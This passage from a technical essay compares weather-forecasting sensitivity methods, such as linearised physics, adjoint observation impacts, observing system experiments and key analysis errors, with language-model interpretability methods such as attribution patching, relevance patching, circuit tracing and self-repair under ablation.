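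Smoothing also makes the scheme less realistic. When a cloud holds a fifth of the critical amount of water, the gentler curve turns 18% of that water into rain in one step, compared with 4% for the original. Janisková and Lopez warn that the changes needed for a well-behaved derivative can degrade the scheme, so developers have to compromise.

Over many time steps, the errors from one steep function can ruin a linear forecast. Janisková and Lopez compared wind changes after 12 hours at a height of about 3 km. The difference between two nonlinear runs fitted on a colour scale that ended at 12 m/s, but the linear model with the original rain formula needed a scale 100,000 times larger. After they smoothed the formula, the linear result agreed well with the nonlinear difference. *Simplified physics, but is it simple?* (Janisková, 2020) shows a temperature map from another unsmoothed run with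 contours five million degrees apart.

### Freezing a coefficient

Developers can also leave the nonlinear formula alone and drop part of its derivative. Turbulence carries heat, moisture and momentum up or down at a rate of roughly KG, where G is the vertical gradient of the quantity and K is an exchange coefficient that depends on how stable the air is. The product rule gives

(KG)′ = KG′ + K′G

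When the air is close to the boundary between stable and unstable, K changes sharply and K′G can become very large. Janisková and Lopez recount that Mahfouf's version set K′ to zero to stop spurious perturbations from growing. This gives the exact derivative of a model whose K is frozen at its control-run value. ECMWF later restored part of K′ at upper levels, reducing it most near that boundary.

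Developers must keep revising such choices. *Linearised physics* (Janisková and Lopez, 2023) reports that the scheme for the drag of mountains on the wind produced strong noise in the linear model. Janisková and Lopez kept the part that represents mountains blocking low-level air and greatly reduced the rest. The linear wind changes then matched the nonlinear ones well. They note that any change to the forecast model, or even to the computer system, can require new checks.

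### Measuring the gain

To test a linearised model, ECMWF runs the full nonlinear model from the background and from the analysis and subtracts one forecast from the other. The linear model then carries the difference between the two starting states forward. Let ε be the mean absolute difference between the linear and nonlinear results. The relative change in error from a new version is

η = (ε_new − ε_old) / ε_old

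and a negative value is an improvement. The comparison uses changes of the size that the assimilation system actually makes.

In the 2012 tests, adding the simplified physics to a dynamics-only model reduced the error over most of the atmosphere, especially near the ground. Averaged over the globe, the reductions for temperature, wind and humidity were each below 20%. But Janisková found that an earlier ECMWF set of simplified physics schemes made temperature predictions slightly worse in parts of the tropics, and that new radiation and cloud schemes corrected this. In a 1999 comparison, the Météo-France set did better than ECMWF's for temperature and wind but worse for humidity, because it had better radiation and worse convection.

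Even a modest reduction in linear error can improve the forecast. Janisková and Lopez ran ECMWF's assimilation system for July to September 2021 with and without the linearised physics. Some cloud and rain observations can't be used without the physics, so they also ran a version that kept the physics but excluded those observations. Compared with that version, the run without the physics produced background forecasts that fit balloon, aircraft and satellite data less closely. Including the physics also improved later forecasts, especially in the tropics.

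### Errors from missing processes

Omitting terms from a derivative can cause more error than the nonlinearity the omission was meant to control. Buizza and Montani (1999), in *Targeting observations using singular vectors*, used singular vectors to find where extra observations would most improve forecasts of five Atlantic cyclones that reached the British Isles. They estimated that such observations could reduce forecast error there by up to 13%. They also compared perturbations in the full model with those implied by the tangent linear model. Gilmour and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to linear processes missing from the tangent linear model, and less to nonlinear effects.

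The twin test can't detect this kind of error. Suppose surface drag halves every wind perturbation during a forecast, but the linear model has no drag. The linear model then predicts twice the actual effect, however small the perturbation. Opposite perturbations still have mirror-image effects, so Θ is zero. The ratio test detects the error because the ratio settles at 0.5.

Leaving a process out of the adjoint can also hide a sensitivity. Janisková and Lopez used an adjoint to trace the error of a 24-hour forecast from August 2010 back to its starting state. With only dry physics in the adjoint, the sensitivity to humidity was small and confined to the most active weather systems. Adding clouds and convection revealed more sensitive areas where those processes were occurring.

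How much it matters to leave out a process depends on the purpose. *An assessment of the singular-vector approach to targeted observing* found that singular vectors without moist processes can still be effective for deciding where to observe, even when moisture is important to error growth. Putting a process back can also introduce errors. *Tangent linear aspects of the Kain-Fritsch moist convective parameterization scheme* (2004) found that perturbations above about 0.3 K or 0.3 grams of vapour per kilogram often switched off this widely used convection scheme, and that for large enough perturbations the linear response typically had the wrong sign.

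### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) altered the derivatives of language models in a similar way. Its method, relevance patching, replaces the gradient in attribution patching with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP, introduced in 2015, explains a network's output by dividing it among the inputs, layer by layer. Its rules aim to keep the total the same at every layer. In practice, the programmer marks certain quantities as constants and runs ordinary backpropagation, so RelP needs no more passes than attribution patching.

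LayerNorm rescales the residual stream by a divisor that RelP treats as a constant. To see the effect, let x = (3, 4) and y₁ = x₁/√(x₁² + x₂²) = 0.6.

| Change | Actual change in y₁ | Exact derivative | Frozen divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ to 0 | −0.60 | −0.38 | −0.60 |
| x₂ to 0 | +0.40 | +0.38 | 0 |
| Both doubled | 0 | 0 | +0.60 |

The frozen rule gives the exact effect of removing x₁, but it ignores the effect of x₂ on the divisor and wrongly predicts that doubling both inputs would change the output. LRP researchers prefer it because its contributions add up to the output of 0.6. Multiplying each input by its exact derivative instead gives 0.38 and −0.38, which add up to zero.

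**Activation functions.** GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, multiplies its input x by Φ(x), a number between 0 and 1. RelP treats Φ(x) as a constant, so the slope becomes GELU(x)/x, which is the slope of a straight line from the origin to the current point. At x = −0.75, the true slope is almost zero. If a patch moves x from −0.75 to 2, the output rises by 2.12. The gradient predicts a rise of 0.002, and RelP's rule predicts 0.62, which is still far too low but large enough to notice. For a plain ReLU, the rule is identical to the gradient, so an inactive neuron still gets zero attribution.

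**Products.** The MLPs in Qwen and Gemma models multiply two branches. RelP passes half of the usual derivative back through each branch. In the earlier example, where the score is 20X², halving the gradient correctly predicts a fall of 180 when X goes from 3 to 0. But when X goes from 3 to 2, it predicts a fall of 60, while the actual fall is 100 and the ordinary gradient predicts 120. Like the activation rule, this rule works for replacing a value with zero but isn't guaranteed to work for replacing it with a value from another prompt.

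LRP's rule for attention treats the attention weights as constants and passes credit only through the values. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list this rule but used ordinary attention gradients in their experiments. Edin and colleagues proposed a modified backward pass that also freezes normalisation, but it uses a softened softmax for the attention derivative instead of freezing the attention weights.

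Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both kinds of estimate with actual patching on 100 prompt pairs like the one about John, Mary and the bag. The table gives the Pearson correlation with the true effects, first for attribution patching and then for RelP.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.55 → 0.99 |
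| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.51 → 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.97 | 0.72 → 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |

RelP did better than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons, often by a wide margin. The gains were smallest for attention outputs, where attribution patching was usually good already. Both methods did worst on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, so it isn't clear how well RelP works on models of the size people now use.

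Correlation also ignores the scale of the estimates, and a single large error can bring it close to zero. In GPT-2 Small, attribution patching was especially inaccurate for the first MLP, which works almost as an extension of the token embedding. Some of the improvement may therefore come from correcting that one layer.

In a separate test on subject-verb agreement, RelP found circuits in Pythia-70M that were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten points, and it used much less computation.

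### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic's interpretability team published in March 2025, replaces parts of the network as well as their derivatives. It builds on the transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). Each transcoder is a wide network trained to imitate the output of one MLP while keeping most of its units, or features, inactive on any given input. The features tend to be easier to interpret than neurons, and the connections between them don't depend on the prompt. *Circuit Tracing* uses a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the outputs of several later MLPs.

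For a particular prompt, the method then freezes the attention weights and the normalisation divisors, as the blog summary *Paper of the Day* explains. Everything between one feature's output and the next feature's input is now linear. The direct contribution of a source feature to a target feature is

a · (eᵀ A d)

where a is the source's activation, d is the vector it writes, A is the frozen route through the residual stream and attention heads, and e is the direction that the target reads. An attribution graph shows these contributions as connections that run from the input tokens through the features to the output logits. It also contains error nodes, constants that make up the difference between the transcoder and the original MLPs on that prompt.

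Suppose a target feature receives 2.5 from one source, −0.7 from another and 0.4 from an error node, for a total of 2.2. Removing the first source lowers the target's input by 2.5, to −0.3. If the target has a ReLU, its activation falls by only 2.2, to zero. The contributions to each feature's input are linear by construction, but the effects of an intervention further along the graph may not be linear.

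The error nodes make the replacement match the original model on the unaltered prompt, so that match is no evidence that the two will agree after a change. Researchers test this by intervening with tools such as the open-source *circuit-tracer*, which lets them set features to chosen values and observe how the model's output changes. Typically, they suppress a group of features that the graph marks as important and check whether later features and the answer change as predicted. If the attention weights stay frozen during the intervention, the test can't reveal errors caused by freezing them.

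Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) reports that the graphs only partially reveal the steps a model takes. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing* reports that about a quarter of prompts gave satisfying insight, and that the graphs don't explain why a head attends to one position over another. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* used the method to study how GPT-2 compares numbers. It found interesting structure, but the results hinted that replacement models may divide a mechanism differently from the original model.

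One successor, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, avoids that problem by tracing circuits through the model's own neurons. It found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control subject–verb agreement. Earlier work had needed far more neurons than learned features for this task. The paper closed the gap by measuring neurons' activations instead of the MLPs' outputs and by using RelP instead of integrated gradients. The choice of backward rule can therefore affect conclusions about which units a model computes with.

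### Judging an altered rule by its predictions

The argument for altering a derivative is that researchers want to predict the effects of patches, which are rarely tiny. But the exact gradient is guaranteed to become accurate as the change shrinks, and no altered rule has that guarantee. An altered rule can also exclude a mechanism in advance. An attention head's output is a sum of products of attention weights and values, so freezing the weights drops a term from the derivative, just as setting K′ to zero does. Queries and keys then receive an attribution of exactly zero, even though they determine where the head attends. AtP\* instead recomputes the attention exactly.

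Neither the ratio test nor conservation of credit can settle the matter. A deliberately altered rule fails the ratio test against the full model, and conservation, like completeness, checks only the total. What both sides want is a good prediction of what happens when someone changes the model, and weather centres already measure this with ε and η. A version for networks would work as follows:

1. Choose the rules, including any that depend on the type of model, using one set of prompts, and then leave them alone.
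2. On new prompts, patch a sample of components in the original network with nothing frozen. Include queries, keys and components with small estimates.
3. Calculate the mean absolute error of the altered rule and of the exact gradient, and compare them using η. Include a path-integrated gradient, which keeps the exact derivative and needs only a few more passes.
4. Repeat this for a tenth of each change and for every replacement value of interest.

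Which rule is more accurate can depend on the interventions used in the test. In the normalisation example, the frozen divisor has a much smaller error than the exact derivative if the test only removes x₁. Averaged over all three changes, however, its error is 0.33, compared with 0.08 for the exact derivative. A rule that does well on patches from similar prompts may therefore do badly on zero ablation, so researchers should test it on the kind of change they plan to make.

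## Comparing attributions with actual removal

Weather centres can check observation impacts against observing system experiments, in which they withhold a class of data for weeks. *Examination of observation impacts derived from observing system experiments (OSEs)* (Gelaro and Zhu, 2009) gave the first detailed comparison of the two methods. They mostly ranked the observing systems alike, although they measure different things.

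### Eight removals

Gelaro and Zhu used NASA's GEOS-5 system to study 24-hour forecasts for July 2005 and January 2006. For each month they ran a control with all the observations and eight experiments that withheld:

- microwave temperature soundings (AMSU-A) from one, two or three satellites (three experiments)
- infrared soundings of temperature and humidity from the AIRS satellite instrument
- balloon soundings
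- satellite winds, which come from tracking clouds and water vapour in images
- aircraft reports
- sea-surface winds from the QuikSCAT satellite.

They began withholding the data several days before each month so that the system could adjust. J was the energy-weighted squared forecast error over the globe, the tropics, or either hemisphere outside the tropics. The adjoint estimates used the Langland–Baker formula, which averages the gradients at the background and the analysis.

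To compare the methods, they expressed each result as a fraction:

adjoint share = estimated impact of one observing system / estimated impact of all observations

removal share = (error without the system − control error) / control error

The adjoint shares add up to one because they divide a single total, but the removal shares come from separate experiments and don't have to add up to one.

Globally and outside the tropics, the adjoint and removal shares agreed fairly well for most observing systems. The exceptions were satellite winds, which had larger effects by removal, and AMSU-A in the southern winter. The methods agreed when one or two satellites were withheld, but withholding all three did much more harm than expected from the adjoint shares, and on some days doubled the forecast error in the Southern Hemisphere.

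In the tropics, several removal shares exceeded 50%. Adjoint shares add up to one, so several of them can't exceed 50% unless others are strongly negative. When Gelaro and Zhu rescaled both sets of tropical results to add up to one, the relative sizes agreed well for everything except QuikSCAT.

### The same percentage of different totals

The adjoint and removal shares can match even when the effects differ in size. In these experiments, the forecast from the background had on average about 35% more error than the control forecast. If the two errors are 135 and 100, the observations remove 35 units of error. If the adjoint method attributes 7 of those units to balloon soundings, their share is 20%. If withholding the soundings raises the error from 100 to 120, their removal share is also 20%, but the effect is 20 units, almost three times the 7 units from the adjoint method.

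Gelaro and Zhu also define a removal share that divides by the same total as the adjoint share, here 35 units, which gives 57% for the balloon soundings. Switching between the two removal shares multiplies every result by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking of the observing systems. It does change how closely the removal shares match the adjoint shares in size, so the agreement in size is weaker evidence than the agreement in ranking.

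### Why removal has a larger effect

Withholding an instrument's data for weeks also degrades the background. Each analysis starts the short forecast that becomes the next background, so the background gradually loses the information the missing instrument would have supplied. The adjoint estimate instead measures what the instrument adds to a background that already includes information from the instrument's earlier data.

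To see how much this mattered, Gelaro and Zhu repeated three of the removals but computed each day's analysis from the control run's background. The effects shrank by two thirds to four fifths, so most of the original effect had come from the background. The new removal shares were closer to the adjoint shares for satellite winds but much further from them for balloon soundings and AMSU-A. Gelaro and Zhu therefore left open how much the background explains the differences between the methods.

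The choice of denominator may explain part of this puzzle. The effect of balloon soundings shrank the least. Reducing the 20 units in the example by two thirds leaves 6.7, which is close to the adjoint's 7. This rough calculation suggests that the adjoint came close to the effect of withholding balloon soundings from a single analysis.

Removal also changes the weights on the remaining data. Suppose an analysis combines a background temperature and two thermometer readings, all with independent errors of variance 1. The best estimate gives each a weight of one third and has an error variance of 0.33. Without one thermometer, the best weights are one half each, and the variance rises to 0.50. If the remaining thermometer kept its weight of one third and the background's weight rose to two thirds, the variance would be 0.56.

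Reweighting therefore reduces the loss when the assumed error statistics are right. In practice they are imperfect, and weather centres tune them for the full set of observations. Gelaro and Zhu did not retune them after each removal, and they warn that their experiments might overstate the value of data as influential as AMSU-A.

### Removing one system and recomputing the rest

Gelaro and Zhu then combined the methods by withholding one observing system and calculating new adjoint shares for those that remained. The tropical figures below are for July 2005 and show how much tropical observations contributed to reducing the global error. The global figures are for January 2006.

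| Region | Data withheld | Remaining system | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tropics | AMSU-A | AIRS | 19% | 37% |
| Tropics | Satellite winds | Balloon soundings | 28% | 47% |
| Tropics | Balloon soundings | Satellite winds | 15% | over 30% |
| Tropics | Satellite winds | AIRS | 19% | slightly harmful |
| Globe | AIRS | AMSU-A | 24% | 33% |
| Globe | Balloon soundings | Aircraft reports | 13% | 22% |

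Some of these increases are just arithmetic. AMSU-A had 18% of the tropical total, so without it the AIRS share would have risen from 19% to 23% even if no other impact had changed. The increase to 37% is much larger, so AIRS probably compensated for some of the loss of AMSU-A. The balloon soundings are less clear. Removing the satellite winds' 15% and the 19% that AIRS no longer contributed raises the balloons' share from 28% to 42% with no change in their own impact. It would be better to report such results in units of J as well as in shares.

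AIRS became harmful without the satellite winds probably because of how the assimilation system uses temperature data. When the system changes the temperature, it also adjusts the wind to keep the two in balance, but the relationship it uses suits the middle latitudes better than the tropics. With enough wind observations, AIRS was still beneficial. In January, withholding balloon soundings had the same effect on AIRS as withholding satellite winds did in July. Gelaro and Zhu could not explain why AMSU-A, which also measures temperature, did not become harmful too.

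### A minimal case of redundancy

Two components are enough to show why attributions need recomputing after a removal. Let a and b equal 1 when present and 0 when removed, and let

J = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

so that J is 1 as long as either component is present. The derivative with respect to a is 1 − b, which is zero when both are present, and the derivative with respect to b is zero for the same reason. Removing either one leaves J at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Along the straight path on which a and b fall together from 1 to 0, each derivative averages ½, so a path-integrated gradient assigns half of the fall to each.

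The opposite case is the earlier example J = ab, in which both components are necessary.

| | Either is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Fall predicted by the gradient for removing a | 0 | 1 |
| Actual fall after removing a | 0 | 1 |
| Actual fall after removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Path-integrated share of each | ½ | ½ |
| Gradient for b once a is gone | 1 | 0 |

The gradient exactly predicts the effect of removing either component alone, but for the redundant pair it does not show that J depends on either one. The path-integrated gradient shows that dependence but has the same value in both columns. After a is removed, the gradient for b rises from 0 to 1 in the redundant case and falls from 1 to 0 in the other case. The shares for AIRS and AMSU-A changed in a similar way, though far less completely.

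Observations are usually only partly redundant. Ingleby's ECMWF training lecture *Data assimilation diagnostics* (2024) gives an example in which the analysis error is 1/√(1 + n) for n observations. The first observation reduces the error from 1 to 0.71, while the tenth reduces it from 0.316 to 0.302. An observation can therefore have a small impact because many others already provide the same information.

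### Comparisons at other centres

In *Forecast sensitivity to observations (FSO) as a diagnostic tool*, Cardinali and Prates (2009) made a similar comparison at ECMWF, but added data instead of removing them. One run used conventional observations and AMSU-A data from one satellite, and the other also used satellite winds. The adjoint estimates came from the full operational set of observations.

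For summer 2006, the adjoint linked certain satellite winds to larger forecast errors over the tropical Atlantic, the Indian Ocean and the western Pacific. Adding satellite winds to the smaller system also increased errors in these areas, but it increased them most in the South Pacific, where the adjoint showed a weaker effect. Cardinali and Prates compared maps without calculating a measure of agreement. The match is still reassuring because the two methods started from very different sets of observations.

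Without further experiments, the adjoint also narrowed the problem to low-level winds derived from visible and infrared images. Cardinali and Prates suspected that incorrect cloud heights caused the problem over the Atlantic, but a trial with reassigned heights showed no significant improvement.

Ingleby reports that removal experiments and adjoint estimates mostly give similar rankings, but warns that the adjoint underestimates the value of anchor observations. Many satellite instruments have systematic errors that the assimilation system has to estimate and correct. Anchor observations, such as measurements of how the atmosphere bends GPS signals, need no such correction and keep the corrections for other instruments from drifting, but the adjoint estimate leaves out this benefit.

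Yamazaki, Miyoshi and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of EFSO at different geographical locations*, asked whether impact estimates could replace removal experiments. They used a version of the method that needs an ensemble of forecasts instead of an adjoint. Their estimates for all observations added up to a change in error of −2.30 J/kg, and the actual change was −2.20 J/kg. This comparison checks only the total, so it doesn't show whether the estimates predict what would happen if some of the observations were removed.

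### Why only about half of observations help

Only about half of individual observations have beneficial impacts, which looks worryingly low. The earlier figure of 50–54%, from Gelaro and colleagues, is for the NASA and US Navy systems, and Ingleby gives 50–52% for ECMWF.

A success rate just above one half is what one would expect even without faulty observations, because an analysis at ECMWF combines millions of observations and most have very small weights. Suppose that a thermometer's typical error is three times the background's and that both errors are normally distributed. The best estimate gives the thermometer a weight of one tenth. The reading then improves the estimate only 55% of the time, even though it lowers the average squared error by 10%. If the thermometer and the background were equally accurate, the reading would help 65% of the time and halve the average squared error.

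Ingleby adds that flaws in the assimilation method and errors in the verifying analysis may also make some observations look harmful. Forecasters can't just discard the harmful ones, because they learn which did harm only after verifying the forecast. Most of the total benefit comes from observations with moderate innovations, each of which improves the forecast moderately, rather than from a few outliers.

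Likewise, a network component that lowers J on one prompt may still raise it on average, so a negative attribution on a single prompt is no evidence that the network would work better without that component.

### Components that compensate for ablated ones

The best-known example of redundancy in a language model is in GPT-2's circuit for completing the sentence about John, Mary and the bag. Three attention heads, the name movers, copy the correct name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing all three lowers the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads compensate by roughly tripling their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation to two other heads. These normally suppress the name the model is about to predict, and they do so less when the name movers are removed.

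McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model completing factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In some cases a later attention layer then contributed more to the predicted token. Late MLPs, which normally lower that token's logit, also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain this.

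Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to individual heads and ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is self-repair. They found self-repair in several model families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect.

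They attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to LayerNorm. Removing a head often shrinks the residual stream, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and amplifies what is left. If the divisor falls by 1%, a logit of 10 rises by about 0.1, which would be a third of the self-repair in the example.

### Standing opposition and dormant backups

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to separate two mechanisms that are both called self-repair. In one, a later component always cancels part of what an earlier one adds. Suppose a head adds 1 to J and a later neuron subtracts 60% of whatever the head adds. Removing the head lowers J by only 0.4, because the neuron's contribution rises from −0.6 to 0. The neuron follows the same rule with or without the head, although the change looks like compensation. A gradient from the clean run correctly predicts the fall of 0.4 and also shows that the neuron lowers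 J.

In the other mechanism, the later component contributes nothing until the earlier one is removed, like b in the redundancy example. An attribution from the clean run can't distinguish such a backup from a component that plays no part in the task.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is mostly standing opposition. They studied four language models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the difference between the logits for "true" and "false". They shifted these neurons' activations in steps from their values on one statement to those on its opposite, and measured how the contributions of later components changed.

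Of the 81 later components, 68 responded almost linearly to the change, and 52 of those moved in the opposite direction to it. Lines fitted at three points also predicted the responses at intermediate points fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the opposition exists before any ablation and that ablation only releases it.

The evidence covers only one task and one output token, and the researchers chose components that promote or suppress words about truth. A dormant backup can also produce a straight line, since the contribution of b in the redundancy example is 1 − a, which is linear in a. The stronger evidence is that some of the components already opposed the correct answer in the clean run.

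### What activation patching can establish

Earlier sections used activation patching as the standard for judging gradient estimates. It is the right standard for predicting what happens when one component changes and the later ones respond, but it doesn't show how much the network relies on that component in the clean run. In the redundancy example, the gradient and single removals both give zero. A high correlation between attribution patching and activation patching therefore can't show that either method identifies all the important components.

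*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point more formally. It shows that the effect measured by activation patching includes interactions, which depend on the states of other components. In GPT-2's name circuit, components whose importance depends on others can look irrelevant or more important than they are. The paper also examines ways to eliminate the interactions by changing the estimator or the unit of analysis, and finds that each fails in predictable cases.

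McGrath and colleagues ask which component is responsible when one layer produces an effect that another would have produced in its absence. More accurate patching can't answer this, because the answer depends on whether one wants to know which component produced the output or which was necessary for it.

Removing components one at a time can badly understate their combined effect. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small transformers to sort numbers and studied components with large gradients but little individual effect. Removing one lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing all of them from a model lowered it by 43.8. Ye calls this 14 times the effect predicted from individual removals, but that compares the combined effect with the average individual effect rather than the sum, so the true factor is smaller. Ye used gradients with respect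 to the network's weights, so the results don't directly test attribution patching.

### Frozen weights

When an observation is missing, a weather assimilation system recalculates the weight on every remaining observation, using a formula designed to give the best estimate from the available data. In the thermometer example, the remaining reading's weight rises from one third to one half. Ablating part of a neural network, by contrast, leaves the network's weights unchanged. Later components change their outputs only because their inputs have changed, and nothing ensures that the new outputs suit the damaged network.

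Weather centres also routinely handle missing data, whereas ablating a component may put a language model in a state it never encountered in training. An ablation can therefore do harm that has little to do with the component's usual role. The closest equivalent to an observing system experiment in a neural network would be to remove a component and then retrain the network, but this would not measure the same thing as ablation.

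The gradual degradation of the background has no equivalent in a single forward pass but may have one in text generation. If the ablation stays in place throughout generation, its effects can accumulate from token to token.

### Choosing the method by the question

| Question | Weather forecasting | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| What does each part contribute while everything else is present? | Observation impact | Attribution patching |
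| What would happen if this part were missing? | Observing system experiment | Ablation |
| Which parts matter more once this one is missing? | Removal, then new observation impacts | Ablation, then new attributions |

Ingleby says that removal experiments definitively answer the question in the second row at any forecast range. For the question in the first row, the adjoint estimate can separate the contributions of individual satellite channels. Neither method alone could have shown that AIRS depended on the satellite winds.

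*Conditional Co-Ablation* is the closest neural-network parallel to the combined experiments. It removed GPT-2's three name movers and tested how well various scores could distinguish the eight known backups from the other heads. The measure was the probability that a randomly chosen backup scores higher than a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

| Score | Probability |
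|---|---|
| Best attribution from the clean run (AtP\* with GradDrop) | 0.665 |
| Gradient after the removal only | 0.767 |
| Change in the AtP\* attribution from before to after the removal | 0.938 |
| Change in the actual ablation effect | 0.941 |

The change in attribution did almost as well as the change in actual ablation effects, which requires two forward passes per head. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score based on ablation effects fell to 0.40, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) likewise found that compensation in a vision model depended on what the removed block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

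The method is less well established for other circuits. The change in ablation effects correlated positively with measured repair in eleven of twelve further tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

Recomputing attributions also makes it practical to search for pairs of components that can replace each other. GPT-2 XL's roughly 1,200 attention heads form about 720,000 pairs, but ablating each head once and recomputing the attributions of all the others takes only about 1,200 forward and backward passes per prompt. This search would still miss larger groups. If any one of three heads is enough, removing one leaves two that can still replace each other, so both of their gradients remain zero. The researcher has to remove two heads together to see the importance of the third.

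## What a large sensitivity does and does not identify

Suppose a forecast model reduces to J = 10a + b. The control run starts from a = 0 and b = 8, so J = 8. The true starting values were a = 0 and b = 6, so J should have been 6. The sensitivity to a is ten times the sensitivity to b, and a reader could take this as support for any of four claims:

- **J would respond to a change in a.** This is true, and it is all that the sensitivity means.
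- **The control run's value of a produced J.** This is false, at least relative to a baseline of zero, because b supplied all of the 8.
- **The starting value of a was wrong.** This is false too, because the whole error was in b.
- **It is worthwhile to intervene on a**, for instance by measuring it more accurately. A better measurement would only confirm that a is 0 and leave J at 8.

Lowering a to −0.2 would nevertheless make J exactly right, which is why the last three claims are so tempting.

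When Errico presented his sensitivity maps for the 1982 storm, he warned that the maps alone don't show where the errors in the starting conditions are or what was important in producing the forecast, and that they don't directly explain why J would change. They do suggest where to look for errors that could have a large effect, which in his case was near a mid-level trough of low pressure. Meteorologists have since tested whether errors lie where the sensitivity is large, and whether extra measurements there are worth making.

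### Key analysis errors

*Sensitivity of forecast errors to initial conditions* (Rabier et al., 1996) took J to be the energy of the two-day forecast error. Rabier and colleagues calculated its gradient with respect to the starting state (the analysis), subtracted a scaled copy from that state and ran the forecast again. In April 1994, this removed about a tenth of the two-day error on average, and the benefit grew over the following days. Forecasters can't use the method in advance because it requires the analysis for two days later. It looked promising as a diagnosis, however, and Rabier and colleagues suggested that defects in the analysis might explain many major forecast failures.

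In *Estimation of key analysis errors using the adjoint technique*, Klinker and colleagues (1998) repeated the step, computing a new gradient from the corrected state each time, and stopped after three rounds. They called the total correction the key analysis errors, the part of the analysis error that was largely responsible for the forecast error. In one case study, adding the correction to the analysis greatly improved the forecast and brought the analysis closer to the available observations.

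They also found that the size of the raw gradient depends so strongly on how unstable the atmosphere is that reading it as a map of errors implied an unreasonably large difference in analysis error between summer and winter. The key analysis errors hardly varied with the season.

### Do the corrections match the observations?

One case study could not show whether the corrections were real errors. Isaksen, Fisher and Andersson (2004), in *The structure and realism of sensitivity perturbations*, tested this at ECMWF with daily forecasts for December 2001 and January 2002. They computed each correction with three norms, because the optimal perturbation depends on the norm. One norm measured energy, another used the assumed error statistics of the background, and the third used approximate error statistics for the analysis.

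On 1 January 2002, a forecast went wrong by up to 12 K east of Japan within two days. According to the energy version, changing the starting temperature over Japan by about 1.2 K would have corrected it.

All three versions improved the forecasts for days two to seven by similar amounts, but the corrections looked very different. The energy correction had fine detail and was concentrated where the atmosphere was most unstable. The other two were smoother and usually largest just north or south of those regions. Over eastern Japan, the energy correction had the opposite sign in places. At most one of these corrections could be the actual error. In *Realism of Sensitivity Patterns*, Isaksen remarks that one could obtain the same delay in error growth in infinitely many ways.

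To test whether any version was realistic, Isaksen and colleagues ran 24-hour forecasts from the corrected and uncorrected analyses and compared both with hourly observations from aircraft, ground-based wind profilers, weather stations, buoys, balloons and satellites. For roughly the first 12 hours, the corrected forecasts fitted the observations worse than the uncorrected ones. After that they fitted better, which is unsurprising because the method minimises the error at 48 hours.

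The wind profilers, all in America, gave the clearest result. They supplied about 80,000 observations for each hour of the forecast, and the corrected forecasts fitted them significantly worse in each of the first 12 hours. Across all the observing systems, only one statistically significant hourly result showed the corrected forecasts fitting better. But the differences were so small that Isaksen and colleagues had to magnify them 25-fold to make them visible in their charts.

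ECMWF had already found that giving the observations less weight everywhere does not improve the forecasts. This is evidence that the original analysis had not followed the observations too closely, which would have explained how a better analysis could fit them worse. The test of the energy version probably favoured the uncorrected forecast for the first three hours, because its forecasts started at 12:00 from an analysis that had used observations up to 15:00. The versions based on error statistics started from a state that depended only on earlier observations, and they gave the same result.

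The Canadian Meteorological Centre's version of the method had a similar problem. *The characteristics of the initial state corrections* (2006) reports that its corrections were strongly out of balance, meaning that the changes to wind and pressure did not fit together as they do in large weather systems. Caron, Yau and colleagues (2007), in *The Characteristics of Key Analysis Errors. Part II*, separated out the balanced part. All of the forecast improvement came from this part, and the rest did not grow. Removing the unbalanced part brought the corrected analysis slightly closer to the observations, but it was still systematically further from them than the original analysis.

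In response to its result, ECMWF stopped developing an assimilation method that used singular vectors to describe the likely errors in detail, and turned to ensembles instead.

### How a wrong correction improves a forecast

In the example with J = 10a + b, the smallest change that lowers J from 8 to 6 reduces a by 0.198 and b by 0.020. This corrects J, but almost all of the change is to a, which was already right. A measurement of a would show that the starting state had become worse. The total squared error in a and b falls only from 4 to 3.96.

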